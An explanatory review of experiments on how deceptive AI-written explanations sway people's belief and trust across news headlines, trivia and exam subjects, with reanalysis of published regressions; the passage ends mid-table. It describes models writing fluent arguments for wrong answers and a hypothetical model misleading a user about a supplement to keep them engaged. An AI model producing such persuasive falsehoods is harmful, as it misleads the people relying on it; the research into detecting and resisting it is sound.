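# How the effect of deceptive AI explanations differs between subjects and kinds of task

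## What a deceptive explanation is and how its effect is measured

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When someone asks one whether a claim is true, it usually gives a verdict and reasons for it, and the reasons can be just as fluent when the verdict is wrong. Researchers in human-computer interaction and computer security have run experiments on how such reasons affect readers.

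A deceptive explanation is an AI-written argument deliberately produced to support a wrong answer or discredit a right one. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same definition. An honest explanation is an AI-written argument for the right answer. It is an open question whether deceptive explanations work equally well on trivia, news headlines, health and science claims, mathematics and reading comprehension, and whether readers who can check the answer are less likely to be misled.

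### One false statement, four kinds of feedback

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, included trivia as well as news. One of its trivia statements was the false claim "The black box in a plane is black". An AI system can respond to this statement in four ways.

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
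|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | Honest bare label: "This is FALSE." | Deceptive bare label: "This is TRUE." |
| Verdict with reasons | Honest explanation: FALSE, because the box is "painted bright orange for improved visibility in case of a crash" | Deceptive explanation: TRUE, because the box has a corrosion-proof aluminium paint "commonly known as matte black" |

GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote both explanations. The researchers gave it the statement and had it complete "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because". The deceptive version relies on an invented detail about paint, and if the detail were real, the conclusion would follow. "Honest" means only that the explanation argues for the correct verdict. One honest explanation correctly rejected the claim that the American health official Anthony Fauci had won the Nobel Peace Prize, but the reason it gave, that Barack Obama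 won the prize in 2009, was a poor one.

The bare labels serve as a baseline. Some people will shift their views towards whatever an AI tells them, even when it gives no reasons, so without the labels nobody could tell how much of the shift the argument caused.

### The five measures

In this design, participants rate a statement from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), read the feedback, and may then revise their rating. The ratings below are invented and are for the black-box statement. Each kind of feedback goes to two readers, whose initial ratings are 3 and 2.

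| Feedback (invented ratings) | First reader | Second reader | Average after | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest bare label | 3 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Deceptive bare label | 3 → 4 | 2 → 3 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Honest explanation | 3 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Deceptive explanation | 3 → 4 | 2 → 4 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

The total effect is the difference that deception makes to the final ratings of the same statements:

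total effect = average rating after deceptive feedback − average rating after honest feedback

For explanations this gives 4.0 − 2.0 = 2.0 points, and for bare labels 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5 points. The added effect of the explanation is how much further the deceptive argument moves people than the deceptive label does:

added effect = total effect with explanations − total effect with bare labels

In the invented example, the added effect is 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 points, so three quarters of the total effect came from the verdict and a quarter from the reasons. Deception lowers ratings of true statements, so both effects are negative for them. Danry and colleagues estimate these effects with a regression, a statistical model that splits the ratings into contributions from several factors. For false statements, the added effect is the coefficient on the combination of deception and explanation, and the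 total effect is that coefficient plus the one on deception alone.

The persuasion gap compares how far people travel from their own starting points:

persuasion gap = average size of change after deceptive explanations − average size of change after honest explanations

In the example, the gap is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. A positive gap is the basis for the claim that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, but it can also arise from where readers start. The invented readers begin at 2.5 on average, so an honest explanation can move them at most 1.5 points, to the bottom of the scale, while a deceptive one can move them 2.5 points, to the top. If both moved readers 40 per cent of the way, the changes would be 0.6 and 1.0, giving a gap of 0.4 even though neither explanation was more convincing. The measure also ignores the direction of change, so a reader who reacts against a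 deceptive explanation and drops from 3 to 2 adds as much to the gap as one who is persuaded by it and rises one point.

Other experiments ask about trust in the AI's answer instead of belief in a statement. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, have people rate their trust from 1 to 7 and define what they call a trust miscalibration gap, or trust gap for short:

trust gap = average trust in wrong answers with deceptive explanations − average trust in right answers with honest explanations

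A reader who could tell good answers from bad would produce a clearly negative number. Zero is already a poor result, because it means readers trust wrong answers as much as right ones. The formula has no term for a wrong answer given as a label without an argument, so it cannot separate the misplaced trust that the argument caused from the trust people would have given anyway.

The last measure is a simple proportion:

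wrong-answer acceptance = wrong AI answers that people judge to be right ÷ all wrong AI answers that people see

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) use the name "misjudgment" for wrong-answer acceptance, the share of wrong answers that people accepted. They also report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Their participants each saw eight AI answers, four right and four wrong. A participant who accepted three of the right answers and two of the wrong ones would have a wrong-answer acceptance of 2 out of 4, or 50 per cent, and a false trust of 2 out of 5, or 40 per cent. The difference can be much larger. If an AI is right on 90 questions out of 100, a person who accepts every answer has a false trust of 10 per cent and a wrong-answer acceptance of 100 per cent.

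These measures cannot be converted into one another. For example, a half-point difference in belief on a five-point scale does not correspond to a known share of accepted answers. Comparisons between subjects are therefore safest within a single experiment that measured them all the same way.

### Deception and honest mistakes

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model could produce this same statement for different reasons. It may lack the facts and have filled in something plausible. Its training may have rewarded agreement with users, and this user seems to believe in the supplement. Or it may have an objective that the user's false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged.

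Researchers disagree about which of these cases to call deception. Shi and colleagues apply the word to any output that systematically produces false beliefs, which covers all three cases. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create a belief that the model considers false. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, leaves intention aside and defines deception by whether the false belief benefits the system, which excludes hallucination, the confident production of made-up content. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also avoids intention, because the field has not settled whether the concept fits language models.

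Experiments on persuasion can mostly avoid this dispute. GPT-3 defended the matte-black box because researchers asked it to. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out, about a different example, that when a human author specifies the deception, it does not originate in an objective of the model's own. In the persuasion experiments, the purpose belongs to the experimenter, who stands in for a propagandist or a fraudster. Human readers' ratings therefore don't show what an AI would do unprompted.

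A mistaken explanation differs from a deceptive one because nobody intended the wrong answer. The scoring rules for raters in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) therefore do not count a miscalculation or a misread option as deception. The same text has the same effect on a reader whether it was written to deceive or by mistake. However, experiments on deceptive explanations show people different texts from experiments on mistaken ones.

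Deceptive explanations differ from an AI's natural errors in how the question and the text are chosen. An AI errs on questions that are hard for it, whereas a deceiver can pick any question, including one that many readers could answer themselves. A deceiver can also choose the most convincing text. Danry and colleagues generated five deceptive explanations for each headline, ranked them automatically and kept the best. Fan and colleagues had a language model rate explanations for trustworthiness and discarded the lowest scorers. Natural errors are not selected this way, which suggests that experiments on error will tend to understate what a determined deceiver could achieve. They could sometimes overstate it, however, because a sincere attempt that goes wrong at the ninth step of ten may be harder to catch than an argument built backwards from a false conclusion.

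The experiment by Palod and colleagues shows how similar deceptive and mistaken explanations can be. They took exam problems that DeepSeek R1 had answered, some of them wrongly, and in one condition had a second model write an argument for each answer, whether or not it was right. Although the second model wrote to support whatever answer it was given, the wrong answers were unintentional, so the results belong with the evidence on error.

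### Who can check the answer

Verifiability is how far a particular person can check an answer to a particular task with the knowledge, materials and time available. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a lay reader while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. Palod and colleagues asked participants, before they saw the AI's answer, to mark each problem as one they knew immediately, one they might solve given more time, or one they could not solve. These self-ratings are only a proxy for verifiability, since people can be wrong about what they know.

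The easiest way to check an answer is to recall it. A person who can't recall it may be able to recompute it by working through the problem or the AI's steps, compare it with a text they have at hand, or look it up elsewhere. Someone who lacks the memory, the skill, the text and access to a good source has no way to check the answer.

| Task | What would settle the answer | What the person asked often has |
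|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Recall or a quick search | Recall for some items; otherwise nothing, unless searching is allowed |
| News headlines | Recall or other reporting | Recall if the person followed the story; little to find if the story is new |
| Health and science claims | Expert sources and the training to read them | Access to sources, often without the training |
| Mathematics and logic | Recomputing | Anything from a full check to none, depending on skill and time |
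| Reading comprehension | The passage | A direct check with the passage in hand; none without it |

Mathematics shows most clearly why the definition refers to what a person can check. Any wrong answer to a well-posed problem can be checked in principle, and any argument for it must contain a false step. Yet Palod and colleagues gave high school graduates problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges because these participants could follow the vocabulary but not verify the result. For them, a mathematics problem ranked near the bottom of the scale, well below an easy reading passage.

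Whether a reader can find the flaw also depends on where it lies. The false claim about matte-black paint gets a fact about aircraft wrong but contains no logical error, so a reader cannot find the flaw by studying the claim alone. When the task is about a reading passage, the flaw is a mismatch between the AI's argument and a text the AI did not write, and the reader can compare the two.

### The hypothesis and what would count against it

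In their research on AI advice in general, *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it helps them verify the AI's answer. Their main example is a maze. Finding a route is slow, but if the AI draws one, anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm that a route exists, but a drawn route that fails it does not prove that the maze has no exit.

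Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when given only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores, without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies when the results were already known. The table also records whether teams made better decisions, which is not quite the same as whether people resist an argument designed to mislead them.

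If the hypothesis holds for deceptive explanations, the total effect and wrong-answer acceptance should both be lower when people are better able to check an answer. The cleanest test keeps the questions and arguments the same and changes only the means of checking, for instance by giving the passage to only half of the readers. Comparing mathematics with news is a weaker test because the two also differ in how much people care about them, what people already believed and how good the AI's arguments are.

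A small added effect would not be good evidence for the hypothesis. If a bare label has already moved people as far as they will go, readers can be thoroughly deceived even though the explanation's added effect is zero. Evidence against the hypothesis would be that readers with the passage, the skill or the time needed to check an answer still accept wrong answers about as often as readers without them. That could happen because the argument misdirects their checking or because they never check.

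## News headlines and trivia compared in one experiment

In their 2024 preprint, Danry and colleagues ran the same experiment on news headlines and on trivia. Deceptive labels without explanations misled people more on trivia than on news, but adding deceptive explanations increased the effect more on news. The evidence is strong for the difference in labels but weak for the difference in explanations.

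### From 14 headlines to two subjects

In a smaller, earlier study, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022) asked 128 people to judge 14 headlines before and after reading an explanation by GPT-3. The accuracy scores reflected how definite each judgment was. Before the explanations, people scored 62.7 per cent on false headlines and 53.1 per cent on true ones. Honest explanations raised these scores to 79.3 and 83.9 per cent, and deceptive ones cut them to 25.8 and 41.7 per cent. Attributing the explanations to a human fact-checker rather than an AI made no detectable difference. The study had no baseline in which people saw labels without explanations.

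The 2024 experiment added bare labels and trivia. It used 28 headlines and 28 trivia statements, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, an online panel, and randomly assigned each person to either headlines or trivia, and to either bare labels or explanations. Of the 589 people who rated headlines, 289 saw bare labels and 300 saw explanations. For trivia, the numbers were 299 and 311. Each person rated 20 statements and saw both honest and deceptive feedback, about half of it deceptive.

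The two sets of statements were very different. Most of the headlines were about American politics, and the false ones included "Dick Cheney Hanged at GITMO". The trivia ranged from Scrabble scores to the London Underground. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues note in *deceptive-ai*, the study's public data repository, that the trivia came from a quiz in the British edition of Cosmopolitan.

### Working out the effects

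The main regression has eight coefficients for each subject. The first is the average final rating of a false statement after an honest label with no explanation. The other seven adjust that rating for true statements, deceptive feedback, feedback with an explanation, and combinations of these. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Coefficient | News | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (false statement, honest label) | 1.68 (0.11) | 2.29 (0.15) |
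| True statement | 1.94 (0.14) | 1.52 (0.22) |
| Explanation | −0.07 (0.06) | −0.02 (0.06) |
| Deception | 0.71 (0.10) | 1.19 (0.10) |
| Explanation × true statement | 0.22 (0.08) | 0.11 (0.11) |
| Deception × true statement | −1.72 (0.14) | −2.57 (0.15) |
| Deception × explanation | 0.32 (0.12) | 0.01 (0.15) |
| Deception × explanation × true statement | −0.72 (0.19) | −0.28 (0.22) |

People who saw a deceptive label on a false headline rated it 0.71 points higher than people who saw an honest label. With explanations, the difference grew by 0.32 points, to 1.03. For false trivia statements, the deceptive label alone made a difference of 1.19 points, and explanations increased it by 0.01, to 1.20.

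True statements need another step, and here the preprint's text is misleading. It presents −1.72 as the effect of deceptive labels on true headlines, and −0.72 as the further effect of explanations. Both numbers are interaction terms, which measure how much the effect on true headlines differs from the effect on false ones. To find the effect itself, one has to add the coefficient for false headlines:

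effect of the deceptive label = 0.71 − 1.72 = −1.01

added effect of the explanation = 0.32 − 0.72 = −0.40

total effect = −1.01 − 0.40 = −1.41

The same sums for trivia complete the comparison:

| Statements | Effect of deceptive label | Added effect of explanation | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| False trivia | 1.19 | 0.01 | 1.20 |
| True headlines | −1.01 | −0.40 | −1.41 |
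| True trivia | −1.38 | −0.27 | −1.65 |

For both true and false statements, the total effect is larger in trivia and the added effect is larger in news. The added effects on true statements are fairly close in the two subjects, though, so the contrast comes mainly from false statements.

The coefficients also give people's average ratings. After deceptive labels, people still rated true headlines slightly higher than false ones (2.61 against 2.39). After deceptive explanations, they rated false headlines higher (2.64 against 2.36). In trivia, deceptive labels alone led people to rate false statements about one point higher than true ones (3.48 against 2.43). People who saw a wrong verdict with no justification in trivia were therefore worse at telling true from false than people who saw a wrong verdict with an argument for it in news.

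### How firm the difference is

Danry and colleagues found a statistically significant added effect in news and none in trivia, but they did not test whether the two subjects differ from each other. An effect can pass the usual threshold in one group and miss it in another even when the two groups are much alike. The published standard errors allow a rough test, which is not one of the preprint's own results. Different people rated different statements in the two subjects, so the errors should be close to independent:

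difference in added effect on false statements = 0.32 − 0.01 = 0.31

standard error of the difference ≈ √(0.12² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.19

0.31 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 1.6 standard errors

The usual threshold for statistical significance is about 2 standard errors. If the subjects did not differ, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in nine. For the deceptive label, the difference is 1.19 − 0.71 = 0.48 points, or about 3.4 standard errors, which chance would produce less than one time in a thousand.

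The total effect on false statements differs by only 0.17 points between news and trivia. In a separate regression on the news explanations, the total effect of 1.03 has a standard error of 0.14, so the difference would be about 1.2 standard errors even if the trivia figure were exact. Bare labels clearly deceived people more in trivia, but deceptive explanations seem to have worked about as well in trivia as in news, and possibly better.

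The experiment does not show that explanations add nothing in trivia. The estimate of 0.01 for false trivia has a margin of error from roughly −0.3 to 0.3, and the upper end is almost as large as the news estimate. For true trivia, the preprint bases its finding of no significant effect on the interaction term of −0.28 (p = 0.19), which tests whether explanations added more on true trivia than on false trivia. The added effect on true trivia itself is −0.27, and the preprint gives no standard error for it.

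The small number of statements is another reason for caution. Only 11 of the 28 headlines were false, so the result for false headlines depends heavily on which 11 the researchers used. Standard errors that account for clustering by statement also tend to be too small when there are so few statements. The trivia comparisons were not preregistered either, meaning the researchers had not committed to them before seeing the data.

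### Whether deceptive explanations beat honest ones

The preprint's title claims that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones. This claim is based on how far each kind moved ratings of the headlines. For true headlines, honest explanations moved ratings by 0.54 points on average and deceptive ones by 0.94, a gap of 0.40. For false headlines, the averages were 0.39 and 0.68, a gap of 0.29.

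In the supplementary tables, the two gaps are in columns headed "News Headlines" and "Trivia Items", but both columns appear to cover only news headlines, split into false and true. Their 2,336 and 3,664 ratings add up to exactly the 6,000 given by the 300 news readers who saw explanations. The split roughly matches the 11 false and 17 true headlines, and the caption describes an analysis of headlines only. A neighbouring table has a similar problem. Its trivia column starts from an average of 0.35 on a scale whose lowest point is 1, and it has 6,000 ratings, whereas 311 trivia readers would have given 6,220.

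Danry and colleagues kept the same column headings in the 2025 conference version, but its main results cover only news. The public summary, MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), also describes only the news experiment. Nobody seems to have published a persuasion gap for trivia, although the public repository includes the trivia ratings needed to calculate it.

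Even for news, the gap depends partly on readers' initial ratings. The tables do not give these, but they can be estimated closely from the other figures. After honest explanations, false headlines had an average rating of 1.61, and ratings had changed by an average of 0.39, so the average initial rating cannot have been above 2.00. After deceptive explanations, the average rating was 2.64 and the average change was 0.68, so the average initial rating cannot have been below 1.96. The same people read both kinds of explanation, so the average initial rating should have been about the same for both, and it must have been close to 2.

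From that starting point, an honest explanation could lower the rating of a false headline by at most 1 point, while a deceptive one could raise it by up to 3. Honest explanations produced about 40 per cent of the possible change and deceptive ones about 23 per cent, so honest explanations were more persuasive relative to the room available. For true headlines, the same reasoning gives a starting point of about 3.3. Honest explanations produced a little over 30 per cent of the possible change and deceptive ones about 40 per cent, so deceptive explanations were still more persuasive for true headlines.

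The 2022 study's results contradict that remaining advantage. On true headlines, where accuracy started near the middle of the scale, honest explanations raised it by 31 percentage points, while deceptive ones lowered it by only 11. The two studies scored answers differently, so the sizes of their effects are not comparable, but the direction of the difference between honest and deceptive explanations is reversed. The evidence that deceptive explanations badly mislead people is much better than the evidence that they persuade people more than honest ones do.

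### Why a label was enough in trivia

Danry and colleagues suggest that people accept trivia answers without reasons because little is at stake, and that they need more persuading about headlines because headlines are more personal. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment measured neither stakes nor personal relevance. The researchers also point to prior knowledge, which participants rated at an average of 2.25 out of 5 for the false trivia and 2.71 for the false headlines.

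The knowledge ratings cannot explain the whole pattern. For true statements, the average rating was 2.28 in both subjects, yet the deceptive label still had a larger effect in trivia. Another problem is that participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so reading a confident explanation may have made them feel better informed.

A simpler version of the knowledge argument may still be right. The participants were Americans taking a British quiz, so few of them probably knew whether Waterloo has more Underground platforms than any other London station. Someone who doesn't know the answer has little reason to resist a label and little ability to judge the argument that comes with it.

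The plausibility of the statements may matter as much as knowledge. An AI that confirms the execution of former vice-president Cheney at Guantánamo Bay is harder to believe than one that confirms that K is worth four points in Scrabble, so its explanation must be more persuasive. The ratings fit this account, since after honest labels false headlines averaged 1.68 and false trivia 2.29. Absurd headlines may also have damaged the AI's credibility. A participant who saw "TRUE" next to the Cheney headline had good reason to distrust later labels, whereas the errors in the trivia were much harder to spot.

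Another possibility is that GPT-3 wrote poor arguments for trivia. To support the false claim that Meryl Streep has won no Academy Awards, it wrote that she "hasn't won any Academy Awards" but has one nomination, which mostly repeats the claim. The published list of statements also appears to contain an error. The deceptive explanation for the false statement that Bugatti cars are made in Italy starts with "FALSE" but then describes the company building cars in Turin. If participants saw it in that form, they read a correct verdict followed by reasons for the opposite one.

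An average added effect of zero could conceal some explanations that did better than a label and others that did worse. In their experiment on mistaken answers, Palod and colleagues found that people trusted the AI's answers less when they considered its explanations unhelpful. Some evidence also suggests that trivia readers paid attention to content. Danry and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the public would think each deceptive explanation supported its verdict. For false statements, going from 0 to 1 corresponded to a shift in belief of 1.26 points in news and 0.73 in trivia.

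The news explanations were often poorly argued, however. GPT-3 defended a headline about Michelle Obama filing for divorce with a quotation about Hillary Clinton's candidacy. The researchers coded only 4 of the 11 deceptive explanations for false headlines as giving reasons that would, if true, establish the verdict, compared with roughly half of those for false trivia. So if the trivia explanations were weaker, faulty logic was not the reason. It also remains unclear whether current models would do better with trivia than GPT-3 did in one or two fixed sentences, or whether an AI would be more persuasive about quiz questions in live conversation.

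Trust in the AI does not explain much of the difference between news and trivia. People who reported more trust were more susceptible to deceptive labels on false statements, but the effect was almost the same in both subjects, at 0.35 points per standard deviation of trust for news and 0.38 for trivia. Participants also took a cognitive reflection test, made up of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Those who scored higher were not detectably less susceptible to deception in either subject.

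Self-rated knowledge seemed to work differently in the two subjects. For each standard deviation of knowledge, the added effect on false statements was 0.18 points higher in news and 0.16 points lower in trivia. The decrease in trivia is not significant by itself, and the preprint's text omits its minus sign. The two results differ by about 2.7 standard errors, by the same rough method as before, but this is one of many possible comparisons, so the difference could easily be a fluke. If it is real, the likely reason is that people who say they know a trivia answer often do, while people who follow politics may feel well informed without knowing whether a particular headline is true.

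### Explanations that do not support their verdict

Readers can check without outside knowledge whether an explanation's reasons, if true, would establish its verdict. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if it passes this check and logically invalid otherwise. GPT-3 supported the false headline about Anthony Fauci winning the Nobel Peace Prize by describing an honour for his research on HIV. The researchers coded this explanation as invalid because a person can be honoured for medical research without winning a Nobel Prize.

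For false headlines, deception raised ratings by 0.92 points when the explanation was valid and by 0.57 when it was invalid, a difference of 0.35 (p = 0.02). The 2024 text describes this result as an increase in belief, which the 2025 version corrects. For true headlines, validity made almost no difference, because the interaction term of 0.31 nearly cancels the −0.35 effect of an invalid explanation.

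In trivia, deception raised ratings of false statements by 1.20 points with valid explanations and 1.07 with invalid ones. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than its standard error of 0.19. The preprint's text gives the difference as 0.26, but its p-value of 0.50 fits the 0.13 in the table. The estimated differences, 0.35 for news and 0.13 for trivia, are less than one standard error apart, so they are not good evidence that people notice bad logic in news but miss it in trivia.

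In the 2025 version, Danry and colleagues report no effect of invalid deceptive explanations on belief in false headlines. Taken literally, that conflicts with the 0.57-point increase. The claim makes more sense if it refers to the effect beyond that of a deceptive label without an explanation, because the label alone raised ratings by 0.71 points and an invalid explanation apparently did no better.

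MIT Media Lab concludes that teaching people logic could help protect them. The experiment gives only limited support for this. Each false headline had a single deceptive explanation, so the experiment compares four headlines with valid explanations to seven different headlines with invalid ones. The seven include the headlines about Cheney's execution, Fauci's Nobel Prize and President Biden having no nuclear launch codes. Readers may have resisted these because they were far-fetched, without noticing the flawed reasoning.

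It is also unclear which ratings the analysis covers. According to the text, it includes only people who saw explanations, which would give 6,000 news ratings, but the table lists 11,780. That is every news rating in the experiment, including those from people who saw only labels and had no reasoning to judge. A better test would show some readers a valid argument for a false headline and others an invalid argument for the same headline, so that only the logic varied.

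## Exam questions from medicine, business, mathematics, history and law

Danry and colleagues compared two subjects. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan compared six, using exam questions instead of headlines and trivia. People trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones in health and business, but much less than right ones in mathematics, history and law. Fan and colleagues conclude that deceptive explanations work best in factual subjects and worst in subjects that call for reasoning. The history result is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, and differences in how easily participants could check the answers explain the pattern at least as well.

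### The questions and the ratings

The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary arithmetic to professional-level law and medicine, and each question has four options. Ordinary workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job platform, answered 34.5 per cent correctly, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever they did not know the answer, they knew the answer to about one question in eight.

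Fan and colleagues recruited 205 adults from an American university and from Mechanical Turk. Participants saw 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation by Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. Thirty of the answers were wrong and ten were right. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and picked the main reason for their rating. The survey took about 45 minutes, or roughly a minute per question.

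The paper's sample task is a question about what stops food from entering the larynx during swallowing. The AI chooses "upward movement of the epiglottis", which is wrong because the epiglottis, the flap that covers the airway, folds down. In its explanation, the AI compares the flap to a lid and cites a well-known physiology textbook. Nothing in the explanation supports the word "upward", but someone who half remembers the epiglottis from school will find the argument familiar.

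### Trust in six subjects

The paper mentions seven subject areas but names only six and gives results for six.

| Subject area | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Trust gap | Number of ratings (wrong, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 | 990, 395 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 | 996, 397 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 | 986, 394 |
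| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 | 826, 162 |
| Social science and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 | 994, 194 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 | 867, 338 |

Across all six areas, trust ratings averaged 4.43 for wrong answers and 4.81 for right ones, a gap of −0.38. Fan and colleagues write in their abstract that people reported nearly identical trust in deceptive and honest explanations. That is true only of the ratings that people said they had based on the explanation, which averaged 4.53 for deceptive explanations and 4.59 for honest ones.

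Nearly all the variation between subjects comes from the wrong answers. Trust in right answers ranges only from 4.56 to 5.04, while trust in wrong ones ranges from 3.71 to 5.10. Comparing each subject's wrong answers with the overall average of 4.81 for right answers gives similar results. Trust in wrong answers is still higher than that average in health and business, by 0.29 and 0.26, and lower in mathematics, law and history, by 0.86 to 1.10.

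The standard error of each gap, calculated from the published variances, is between 0.09 and 0.15. The difference of 1.37 points between health and mathematics is more than seven standard errors, so chance in the ratings can't explain it. The gaps for mathematics, law and history are too close to rank, because the largest difference among them is 0.26 points, with a standard error of about 0.19. Another version of the paper gives ratings of 3.82 and 4.92 for politics and history, which makes the history gap −1.10, slightly smaller than the one for law.

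### Why history does not fit

According to Fan and colleagues, an authoritative tone and plausible statistics make wrong answers convincing in factual subjects, while people examine the argument more closely in subjects that depend on logic or interpretation. This explanation depends heavily on who classifies the subjects. Fan and colleagues classify history as interpretive, and history exams may test interpretation, but history is also full of facts, and an AI can invent a date or a quotation as easily as a medical reference.

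The paper classifies business in two different ways. When discussing which styles of reasoning people trust, it groups business with history, law and mathematics as subjective or demanding subjects, and the physical sciences with biology as factual ones. When discussing the trust gaps, it treats business as factual. Under the first grouping, the factual subjects have gaps of +0.34 and −0.08, and the other four range from −1.29 to +0.51, the largest positive gap of all. The results seem to have influenced the grouping.

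The format of the questions suggests another explanation. Many of MMLU's high-school history questions come with a historical document. One example from Hendrycks and colleagues quotes the 1534 Act of Supremacy, which made Henry VIII head of the Church of England, and asks what Parliament wanted to argue. One wrong option is that the Act would exclude Henry's heirs, but the passage includes "his heirs and successors". A reader can reject that option without knowing any Tudor history. Their anatomy example asks for the embryological origin of the hyoid bone, a small bone in the neck, and has no passage to check the answer against.

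A passage doesn't always help readers answer the question. Another example quotes Thomas Paine on government as a necessary evil, then asks which act of the federal government the Anti-Federalists most condemned. Answering requires knowing about several rebellions the passage doesn't mention. MMLU also has questions on politics and prehistory without a document. Fan and colleagues do not list the questions they used or say whether they showed the documents, so this explanation of the history result is plausible but unconfirmed.

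The survey also immediately warned anyone who left its page, and the researchers excluded nine people who left it more than five times. Participants could still recompute a sum or reread a passage, but they could not easily look up a fact about the epiglottis. Health and business questions depend heavily on facts that people must remember or look up, so the rule probably hurt participants most in those two subjects, where the trust gap was positive. The result is therefore a poor guide to how people with a search engine would judge health advice, which other experiments have studied directly.

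School knowledge may have helped with history too. The participants were mostly young (84 of the 205 were aged 18 to 24), and many had presumably studied American history and government recently. Fewer would have studied accounting or clinical medicine. The experiment did not test participants' prior knowledge of each subject.

Mathematics differs from the other subjects in the kind of explanation people saw. Fan and colleagues varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout of the explanations, and they used derivations and proofs as evidence only in mathematics and logic. The ten least trusted combinations of styles all included a derivation or proof. Readers may have spotted the false step, because a derivation or proof has to include it. But the evidence for this is weak. The mathematics ratings were spread over dozens of combinations, so each average probably rests on only a few ratings,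 and several of the most trusted combinations also used proofs.

The result for social science and law has no equally good explanation. Law questions often describe a dispute in detail, which gives readers some facts to compare with the AI's explanation. In one of Hendrycks and colleagues' examples, a salesman ignores a warning sign and is injured by an explosive buried in the driveway. Most people have a view on whether he should get compensation, but that view may not match the law.

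### Easy and hard questions

A question's difficulty made as much difference as its subject. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the difficulty of each question from 1 to 9. Fan and colleagues classed ratings of 1 to 3 as low, 4 to 6 as medium and 7 to 9 as high.

| Difficulty | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
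| High | 4.72 | 4.52 | +0.20 |

The figures for right answers at medium and high difficulty are calculated from the regression coefficients. On hard questions, right answers score 0.20 points below wrong ones. The interaction term for medium difficulty is 0.29, so right answers there score −0.20 + 0.29 = 0.09 points above wrong ones. The paper's text gives 1.49 as the difference on easy questions, but that is also an interaction term. The actual difference is −0.20 + 1.49 = 1.29, which matches the averages.

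Trust in wrong answers rises by 1.10 points between low and medium difficulty and then stops rising. This is what one would expect if readers are protected by checking answers themselves, because once a question is too hard for them to answer alone, making it harder removes no further protection. The small preference for wrong answers on hard questions arises because trust in right answers falls by 0.36 points between medium and high difficulty. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this preference runs from 0.05 to 0.35, so it may be real but very slight. It is much clearer that people could not tell right answers from wrong ones on hard questions.

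GPT-4o's scores are an imperfect guide to what people find hard. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) compared several models' difficulty labels with measured difficulty on a large reading and writing test. GPT-4.1 did best, with an agreement score of 0.578, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. All the models were poor at identifying hard questions. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) suggests this is because a model that solves a problem easily may not detect what makes it hard for an average learner. Random errors in the labels would blur the difference between easy and hard questions, so the true effect of difficulty could be larger than the table shows.

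If errors in the difficulty labels varied by subject, some of the apparent effect of subject would really be an effect of difficulty. For example, a model might easily answer a one-line question about the hyoid bone because it has the fact stored, while hardly any participant could. The health questions would then be harder for people than their labels imply.

Each participant got a balanced mix of subjects and difficulty levels, but some subjects may still have had harder questions than others. For example, the easy questions could have been mostly about history and the hard ones mostly about medicine. Fan and colleagues report subject and difficulty separately, so their results do not rule this out. But if difficulty, as GPT-4o labelled it, were all that mattered, every subject's average trust in wrong answers would be a weighted average of the scores for the three difficulty levels (3.69,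 4.79 and 4.72). Health and business, at 5.10 and 5.07, are above all three. History, at 3.71, would fit only if almost all of its questions were easy. An uneven mix of labelled difficulty could therefore explain part of the pattern, but not all of it.

### Knowing the answer and relying on the explanation

People's reasons for their ratings point to knowledge as the main protection:

| Main reason for the rating | Share of ratings (wrong, right) | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Trust gap |
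|---|---|---|---|---|
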